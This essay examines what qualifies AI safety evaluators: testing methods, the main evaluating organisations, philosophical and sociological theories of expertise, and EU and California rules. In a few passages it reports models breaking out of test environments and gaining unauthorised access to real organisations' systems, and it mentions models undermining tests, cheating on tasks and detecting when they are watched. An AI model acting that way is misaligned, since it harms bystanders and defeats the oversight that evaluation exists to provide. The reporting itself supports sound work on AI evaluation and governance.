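# Who counts as a qualified AI safety evaluator: expertise, independence and recognition

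## What AI safety evaluation is and who does it

An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built on one, to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before releasing a model, and increasingly invite outside organisations to run some too. The results help a developer decide whether to release a model, delay it or limit what the public can do with it. Unlike financial auditors, AI safety evaluators have no licensing body. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

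One common kind of evaluation is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of information, the "flag", on a target computer, gives the model software tools and asks it to find the flag. A program can mark the result, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't, and the tester can make the exercise harder by adding steps. The British government's AI Security Institute uses the format extensively, according to its 2024 account, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It also gives models batches of questions and has a second AI model mark the answers against a rubric written by experts. Its "human uplift" studies measure whether people do better at a task with AI help than with existing tools such as internet search.

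Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm. At the institute, specialists may take a model through the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. The quick automated tests take a few days, while full expert red teaming can take several weeks.

An AI audit checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria. For example, if a company has promised in its published safety policy not to release a model until a safeguard passes a certain test, an auditor would read the internal records of the release decision, interview the people who approved it, perhaps rerun the test, and report whether the company kept its promise. An audit may therefore include evaluations, but much of it concerns the organisation and its records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want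 audits to cover information security, the company's internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions. Journalists and lawmakers often treat "evaluator" and "auditor" as the same job, but they require different skills. Someone who is very good at eliciting dangerous capabilities from a model may not know what to look for in board minutes.

### Who the evaluators are

AI developers do most of the testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside new models), identified who ran 519 evaluations and found that 68% were internal. This figure counts citations and doesn't measure how thorough each test was. Anthropic's in-house group is the Frontier Red Team. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how the team's head of cybersecurity testing set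 a thousand copies of a model to hack simulated targets in 2024. Teams like this can usually see far more of a model than any outsider, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

Several governments have their own testers. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had similar institutes by 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar*. State bodies can draw on national-security knowledge that a private group would struggle to obtain. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American testing before release with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

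METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best known of the nonprofits. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, as she explained in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Its researchers test whether models can carry out long tasks without help, acquire resources, copy themselves or undermine the tests, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Transluce is a nonprofit research group, and SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research, based in Britain, is another third-party evaluator.

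Commercial firms do some of the same work for a fee. EquiStamp builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and Irregular supplies environments for cybersecurity tests. Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, also evaluates models. University groups design public benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts academics, independent labs and auditors in one category, and warns that any of them may face a conflict of interest if they take money from the companies they test.

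Anyone with an account can also probe a public chatbot and report what goes wrong. These unaffiliated testers have little protection, whereas outsiders who find flaws in software security have legal safeguards and can earn cash rewards known as bug bounties. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted stronger legal and technical protection for people who test AI, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

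The organised part of the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification bodies.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 two developers disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations. OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models; METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research later investigated. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise, according to its report *Investigating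 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Until these incidents, the main risk of a badly run test had been a wrong result, but they showed that it could also harm bystanders.

Lawmakers and developers both turned to outside evaluators. California passed two laws on the subject in September, nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI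 had already pledged to embed evaluators in their offices. The supply of evaluators has not kept up with demand, and Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reported.

### What "qualified" can mean

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). People who call an evaluator qualified may mean that it is competent, is independent, has the means to test, or is recognized.

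Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations in the evaluation business, describe competence as the ability to design an evaluation, apply the methods, interpret the results and notice when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Competence is always specific to a subject. Jefferson Public Radio reported that guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and colleagues call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, among other fields. Few organisations with a few dozen people could cover all of these.

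Independence, meaning freedom from financial, professional or personal ties that could bias a judgement, comes in degrees. METR said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products gave it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, and that some of the people involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff. According to NPR, METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Accenture, the consulting firm that became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other companies.

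Testing an AI model requires access, time, computing power and money. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model, with capped usage, and that some now get days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). When a client asked EquiStamp for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws, EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market.

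Recognition means that an influential body, such as a government, a regulator or a developer, accepts the evaluator as fit for the job. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The decision gave Scale AI official standing but left open whether a company that sells training data to the AI industry is well placed to judge the industry's models.

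SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model is a simple case of an evaluator with one kind of qualification and not another. SecureBio specialises in biology, and OpenAI chose it for the job, so it had recognition and apparently competence. The two agreed on five business days for the test. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed that it reduced the scope of its work and got only four days. The 20-day figure comes from evaluators, who have an interest in asking for more time, but four days was also less than OpenAI had agreed to, and a stronger team of biologists would have faced the same deadline.

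Claude models reached the open internet from a test environment that belonged to Irregular, an evaluation partner of Anthropic. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew until Anthropic's review in July. Being chosen by a leading developer evidently didn't guarantee that Irregular's test was safe to run. One lapse doesn't make a firm incompetent, though, and Anthropic accepted that its own checks had failed too.

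These qualities can also conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met AI company staff during their careers, so a strict rule on personal ties would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Evaluators may also give up some independence to get the access they need for testing. Developers grant that access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

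### An unsettled science

Evaluators acknowledge that their methods are limited. In 2024 the AI Security Institute called the science of evaluation "too nascent" to certify that a system is safe. Barnes told TIME that year that policymakers were relying on safety tests that might not exist yet. Grey and Segerie (2025) reviewed the literature in *Safety by Measurement* and concluded that benchmarks often fail to show the upper limit of a model's abilities or to predict how it will behave in use.

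The people NPR interviewed in September 2026 did not think this had been fixed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step up, from a model to a full system to several agents working together, adds new sources of variation. "It's a mess," Reuel said. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce and chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, said there was no single answer to whether today's evaluations are sufficient.

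Some evaluations get harder as models improve. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Older benchmarks also stop being informative once every model does well on them. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, companies may simply be training on the test.

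Despite these problems, Stosz counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a very long-term goal. The methods seem to work much better for some questions than for others.

Safety evaluations provide the weakest evidence when they find nothing. If an evaluator tries and fails to get a model to help with a dangerous task, the model may be incapable of it, or the evaluator may not have been skilled enough at writing prompts, retraining the model or equipping it with tools. The AI Security Institute uses all of these techniques, and it wrote in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a system as a determined attacker could. The result of a test therefore depends partly on the evaluator's skill. Grading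 that skill would require already knowing what the model can do, which nobody knows for a new frontier model.

Forensic science partly gets around this problem by having laboratories take proficiency tests. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar for AI evaluators, with some test cases slipped unannounced into ordinary work. This could show whether someone runs a known procedure correctly. But as they point out, applying a method properly does not establish that the method supports the conclusion drawn from it. If a benchmark poorly predicts how models behave in use, an exam in running it will certify a skill of doubtful value.

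They propose that an authority first require what it can check now, which is technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant domain and documented quality control, and then add validated methods as they appear. That seems sensible and would catch some real failures. An inspector can check whether a test environment is sealed off from the internet, or whether an evaluator disclosed what they had no time to try. A credential granted on those terms would be evidence of careful work, but much weaker evidence that an evaluator is right when they report that a model is safe.

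## How non-experts can judge experts: theories from philosophy and sociology

Officials who have to choose an AI evaluator, and members of the public who read the evaluator's report, usually can't repeat the tests, so they have to judge the evaluator instead. Plato raised the same difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*. He asks whether a "novice", who has no opinions on a subject or no confidence in them, can have good reasons to trust one expert more than another when the two disagree.

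The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman answers that a novice who lacks those reasons can still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. Some philosophers remain unconvinced. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices would do badly if they tried to settle disputes between experts themselves, but argues for also giving up Goldman's problem.

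Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. An expert's knowledge must also meet some minimum, though a vague one. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone who is slightly less wrong is not an expert. This matters in a field as young as AI evaluation, where someone could know more about testing models than almost anyone else and still not know enough to say whether a model is safe.

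### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. AI evaluators provide some of this evidence much more readily than the rest.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only another expert can check. A novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything her rival says and the rival can't answer her rebuttals, she probably knows more, although Goldman warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. But someone reading about a new AI model will often find only one evaluator's finding on a given risk, with nobody arguing the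 other side. The reader can still check plainer facts in the report, such as how many days the evaluator had and who paid. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it got four days with OpenAI's Astra model. Such facts can give a reader grounds to trust a report less, but they can't show that its conclusion is right.

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods they think fundamental and who accept what they regard as the basic facts of the field. A credential is therefore only as good as the examiners' methods and beliefs. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had many credentials but doubtful expertise. AI evaluators have no licence, so outsiders rely on substitutes such as a university degree, a former job at a well-known laboratory, or previous work for a developer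 or government.

Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who paid an AI evaluator, and many evaluators will say. It doesn't prove that sponsorship biased anyone's judgement, since companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well.

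A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. Goldman's example is a research community that exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding. AI evaluators could be biased in either direction, because they need developers' goodwill to get access but alarming findings also bring them attention and donations. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, or when nobody can tell which ones are, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Comparing two evaluators' interests doesn't help much in that case.

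Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore tell, without learning any astronomy, that an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether it runs again after a repair.

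The prediction "this model is safe" is much harder to check than the prediction of an eclipse. A serious incident could refute it, but a year without one is only weak evidence for it, because perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model or some other safeguard stopped them. A correct warning may also go unconfirmed if the developer fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it. Narrower statements are easier to check. If an evaluator reports that a model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, and users get it to do so a month later, everyone can see the mistake. An evaluator who published many such statements would build up a record that outsiders could score, as they already can with forecasters. Few evaluators have had time to do this, since even METR dates only from 2022.

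### When two reports count as one

Goldman uses a little probability theory to show that agreement among experts, which looks like the simplest evidence to use, may add nothing to one expert's opinion. For example, three evaluators calling a model safe may be no better evidence than one doing so.

Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be safe as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. An evaluator says "safe" with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. A "safe" verdict is therefore four times as likely if the model is safe (0.8 / 0.2), and hearing one moves the reader's odds to 4 to 1. If a second evaluator, equally good and working separately, also says "safe", the reader multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 1.

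Now suppose that the second evaluator repeats the first one's verdict. If the first evaluator reports that the model is safe, the second will too, whether or not it is. The second report therefore adds no information, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, as they would with ten such followers.

A second evaluator's agreement can add nothing even if they don't always copy the first. Agreement supports a first report of "safe" only if the second evaluator is more likely to agree when that report is right than when it is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases, say 40% of the time, a "non-discriminating reflector". Most real evaluators probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. If the second evaluator copies the first half the time and otherwise does an independent test, the chance of agreement is 0.9 when the model is safe and 0.6 when it isn't, so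 agreement multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5.

| Reports of "safe" | Odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two, the second a copy | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two, the second a copy half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two, fully independent | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The same calculation shows why a minority can count as much as a crowd. If ten reports of "safe" all follow one original, together they raise the odds of safety only to 4 to 1. A single independent report of "unsafe" from an equally good evaluator divides those odds by four, which returns the reader to 1 to 1.

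Good evaluators will often agree even when they are independent, because they are responding to the same model. They lack independence if they would also agree when they were wrong, which can happen without either copying the other. Goldman notes that people in one field very commonly take their views from the same third party. For AI evaluators, that third party could be a benchmark. If two teams run the same test questions and the questions miss a danger, both teams will miss it, however honest and careful they are. The second run protects against slips in the first, such as a badly configured tool, but it can't find dangers the questions don't cover.

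Shared training and shared funders can have a similar effect. People who learned red teaming from the same few colleagues will tend to try the same attacks, and organisations that depend on the same donors may study the same risks. If the critics who call the field a monoculture are right, agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently.

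Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add support to the first. The second expert can reach the same conclusion by a separate route, as when one team uses automated tests and another has specialists attack the model by hand. Or the second expert can start from the first report, look hard for flaws in its reasoning, and endorse it only if they find none. An authority that wants a second opinion could ask for either. Hiring a second organisation to repeat the first one's procedure would usually add less.

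### Experts without certificates

Goldman's novice chooses between people who already present themselves as experts. Sociologists of science have argued more about who should count as an expert. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) divides the issue into two problems. The problem of legitimacy arises when the public stops accepting decisions that affect everyone but are made by a small group of certified scientists. The usual remedy is to let more people take part, which creates the problem of extension, or how far to widen participation. If everyone's view of a technical matter counts equally, there is no longer any distinction between experts and non-experts.

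Collins and Evans describe three waves of thinking about scientific expertise. In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists and the public largely assumed that scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often in others. From the 1970s, sociologists showed how much scientists rely on ordinary social reasoning to settle disputes, which made it hard to say why their advice should carry special weight. Collins and Evans proposed a third wave that would treat expertise as real and acquired through experience. They wanted this because politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so officials have to decide who the experts are before anyone knows who was right. Governments choosing AI evaluators face the same problem.

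Collins and Evans draw the line between specialists, with or without certificates, and everyone else. A scientist outside their own specialism counts as a member of the general public. Such scientists can be more misleading than the rest of the public, because they hear simplified accounts of other people's research and become more certain of the results than the people who did the work. By this standard, a famous professor of machine learning who has never tested a model for dangerous abilities has no special authority to judge an evaluation.

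Collins and Evans also distinguish between contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, and interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do that work. A sociologist gains roughly the second kind after a long stay in a physics laboratory. AI evaluation needs plenty of both. A biologist who tests whether a model could help to make a pathogen contributes biology, but has to talk to engineers who know how to get the most out of the model. Collins and Evans argue that when two groups of experts combine their knowledge, at least one must be able to talk in the other's terms, and that group has to take responsibility for combining it. An official who designates evaluators also seems to need interactional expertise, or someone on the staff who has it.

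Their main example comes from a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists first reassured local sheep farmers, then severely restricted the movement of their animals. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep behave on the hills and where the rainwater goes, which was relevant to limiting the contamination. They had also lived for decades near the Sellafield nuclear site. The scientists showed little interest in learning from them.

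Collins and Evans think the farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, so they reject the common reading of the case as proof that the lay public has expertise. They separate the farmers' knowledge from their rights as owners with a thought experiment in which London financiers buy the farms just before the disaster and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers now have the owners' right to a say, but the farmers are still the ones who understand the sheep.

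It is less clear how much the farmers' knowledge would have changed policy. Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, points out that Wynne never explains what officials would have done differently, apart from paying financial compensation. The farmers accepted that some restrictions were necessary. They objected that the officials seemed not to understand hill farming, for instance that lambs have to be sold in the autumn when they are neither too lean nor too fat. So the case is good evidence that certified experts can overlook relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that listening to the farmers would have changed the decision.

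AIDS activists in the United States had more success. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied how they won a say in the design of clinical trials, partly by pointing out that desperate patients would break rules against taking other medicines. Collins and Evans stress that the activists could contribute from the start but were heard only after they had learned the language of the science. They also acknowledge a less cheerful reading, that scientists accepted the activists only once they behaved, and perhaps thought, like scientists. Recruiting critics on those terms would add little independence to the field of AI safety evaluation.

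Collins and Evans don't always want more people to take part in technical judgements. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of an audience and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone this didn't convince would never be convinced. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the crash worse. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge blaze and concluded that the fuel had failed, although specialists thought that the fire was less severe than it looked and that some passengers could have escaped. In both cases the public watched a real test and had no way of knowing what it meant. People who watch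 a video of a chatbot refusing or complying with a dangerous request have the same problem.

### Who decides what the question is

The paper drew replies the following year, including Wynne's *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and Jasanoff's *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). Their main objection was that someone has to decide what the question is before anyone can say who is an expert in it.

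Five years later, Wynne (2008) restated the argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, where he says that his quarrel with Collins and Evans was never about how much expertise laypeople have. When officials treat a dispute over a new technology as a question of risk, they assume that risk is what people are worried about. They then conclude that anyone who still objects after hearing the risk assessment has misunderstood the science. But the objectors may be worried about something else, such as whether they can trust the institution they will come to depend on. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and policy, makes a related point in *Technologies of Humility*. She puts framing first among the things that governments should examine when they assess a technology, ahead of who is vulnerable and who gains or loses.

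Collins and Evans would leave the choice of question to politics and then bring in experts. Wynne doubts that anyone can separate these stages neatly, because officials and scientists settle the question together and then present the result as pure science. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) later agreed that the final decision is always political, but still wanted as many technical questions as reasonable to be asked, answered and publicised first.

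Both sides seem right about AI evaluation. Once the question is whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, some people are clearly better than others at answering it. But a developer who chooses that question also decides that biologists are the relevant experts. If the question were whether the model harms lonely teenagers, the list of qualified evaluators would be very different. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, how to score it and how to interpret the results, and an evaluator can be competent and well paid without having any.

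Grundmann also disagrees with Collins and Evans, who think an expert remains an expert even if nobody recognises it. Grundmann thinks expertise exists only in relation to a client who wants advice on what to do, and that clients, more than fellow specialists, judge whether someone has it. This describes consulting well, but it is an awkward standard for AI safety, where the client is often the developer and the people exposed to the model have no say in the hiring. Collins and Evans separate competence from recognition, which at least makes it possible to say that a developer has hired the wrong evaluator.

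### Credentials and exclusion

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists distinguish science from other activities to protect their authority, funding or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

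Scientists can also relax a boundary when it suits them. Collins and Evans recall that when the French researcher Jacques Benveniste reported evidence that seemed to support homeopathy, the scientists who examined his claims brought in stage magicians, despite their lack of scientific credentials. This may have been a sensible use of people who know how tricks work, or a quick way to discredit an unwelcome result.

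Because boundary-work can be self-serving, rules for who may evaluate deserve a close look when established evaluators write them. It isn't always self-serving, since any field has to turn some people away. AEF-1, the standard that calls for longer testing periods, came from evaluators, but newcomers would also want enough time to finish the work. A rule requiring previous work with a leading developer would be more suspicious, because no one could meet it without such a developer's help.

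The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two other ways knowledge can be lost. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves. Fricker's example is the white jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that refuses to believe a Black defendant. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because people like them had too little part in shaping the available concepts. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it struggled to say what was wrong.

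A developer treats a tester unjustly if it ignores a well-documented report because of the tester's nationality or accent, but would have acted on the same report from a colleague. Giving less weight to a tester who has shown no sign of skill isn't unjust. Hermeneutical injustice could occur without anyone being prejudiced. If a user describes a harm that fits none of an evaluation's categories, even a sympathetic evaluator may have no way to score it unless somebody changes the categories.

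Goldman's account of track records suggests one condition under which a credential is a fair proxy for skill. If outsiders can verify that some experts succeed, and those experts train or examine others, it is reasonable to trust the people they pass. Flying instructors meet this condition easily, since anyone can see whether the plane lands. Proficiency tests could meet it for some of an AI evaluator's skills. For example, if an examiner hides a flaw in a model, even an outsider can see whether the candidate finds it. But outsiders can't yet use such tests to check an evaluator's judgement that a new frontier model is safe.

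The credential also has to match the job. Jasanoff told the podcast Social Science Bites (2022) that a qualification "sets boundaries on what you know" and on what you don't. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that someone can run an evaluation properly, but also a hint that they may never have studied how a teenager in distress talks.

A credential reproduces the existing group when examiners reward agreement with methods that no outsider has checked. One test is whether someone with practical skill but no degree, like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, could earn it. Such a person could pass an exam in finding hidden flaws, but couldn't meet a requirement for papers at the main machine learning conferences, however good they were at breaking models.

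Excluding such people can make the evidence worse even if they are less accurate on average. The reader in the earlier example had odds of 4 to 1 after one report of "safe". A second accredited evaluator who ran the same benchmark in the same way, without mistakes, would not change those odds. An outsider who used a different method and was right only 70% of the time would raise them to a little over 9 to 1 by agreeing. But an outsider who did no better than chance would add nothing, and the authority has to tell the two kinds of outsider apart without relying on credentials, which both lack.

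## What laws and codes require of an evaluator

The European Union published criteria for AI safety evaluators in July 2025, and California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026. Neither requires a degree. They differ on money and on who decides whether an evaluator qualifies.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced models and significantly affects the European market. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what evaluators need in two appendices to its safety and security chapter. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said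 they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A few developers will therefore probably hire most of the evaluators.

Appendix 3.4 applies to every team that evaluates a model for these purposes, including the developer's own staff. The members need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk between them, and the Code lists three indicative ways to show either:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
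- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that has passed peer review or come into wide use;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a related one.

An evaluator needs only one of these, so a programmer who left school at 16 could qualify through engineering experience or by writing a test that other evaluators have adopted.

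Appendix 3.5 adds three requirements for external evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in conducting model evaluations. They must have suitable information security. If the work involves commercially confidential information, they must also agree to protect it.

Experience is likely to be the hardest of these requirements for a newcomer to meet. A developer can put a biologist who has never tested a model on a team with engineers who have tested many, but an outside organisation can't offer only a biologist, however distinguished. The Code doesn't specify how much experience is enough or whether it must involve the newest models.

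The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its affiliates. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions, and the Code mentions contracts and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to secure this. The Code sets no threshold for when a fee becomes financial dependence. An evaluator that earns 2% of its income from one developer would probably meet the definition, while one that earns 60% would struggle to.

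The developer appoints the evaluator and so is the first to judge whether the evaluator qualifies. The EU's AI Office can check the developer's compliance, but the Code does not provide for a list of approved evaluators.

Developers can skip external evaluation in two situations. One is when a new model is no riskier than an earlier model that has already met the Code's conditions, with no higher benchmark scores and no other sign of greater danger. The other is when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't find an adequately qualified evaluator. In that case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

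An exemption of this kind makes sense while the field has only a few dozen organisations. But it also gives developers an incentive to interpret "adequately qualified" strictly, because that makes it easier to conclude that nobody qualifies. A company that received five applications could reject them all for lack of experience and use only its own tests. The AI Office could object, but it would have no agreed standard of experience to cite.

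The developer must also give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, including, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. AEF-1 has the same figure, so support for it extends beyond the evaluators who would benefit from it.

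The Code also requires evaluators to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. This may be a better test of competence than any of the listed qualifications. The standard is demanding, and even the AI Security Institute did not claim to meet it in 2024.

### The Commission's own experts

Article 68 of the EU AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who support the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission selects them for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. They must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographical representation on the panel.

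If the Commission evaluates a model itself, it may appoint outside experts, including panel members, all of whom must meet the panel's conditions. These experts must be independent of the whole industry, whereas an external evaluator under the Code need only be independent of the company whose model it tests. For example, someone who works for Google could not sit on the panel but could meet the Code's definition of an external evaluator for an OpenAI model, although a sensible conflict-of-interest policy would rule them out.

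### California's registry and its verification bodies

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 regulates who may sell audits, and SB 813 creates a higher, optional status for some auditors.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Testing only whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't seem to meet that definition, so much of the work that METR and SecureBio do may not require registration.

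Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that cites the standards it uses, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy. There is no exam, but registered auditors must make sure that the people on each job together have the necessary skills. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

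The rules on independence are more detailed than the European ones. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. It also can't audit its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls couldn't later audit them.

Under AB 1405, each audit report must describe its limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence. This would force every auditor to disclose the kind of problem that SecureBio disclosed voluntarily. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

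Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but if they follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting the rules on independence and competence, and most of those on what a report contains. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This arrangement avoids putting accountants under two sets of rules, and covered audits of internal controls resemble their existing work. However, the accounting profession wrote its standards for a different subject, and a scrupulously independent accountant may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's safeguard works.

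SB 813 lets the agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The final text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Applicants have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. When it writes its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods for doing so;
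- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise";
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- has no operational or management dependence on the company it assesses.

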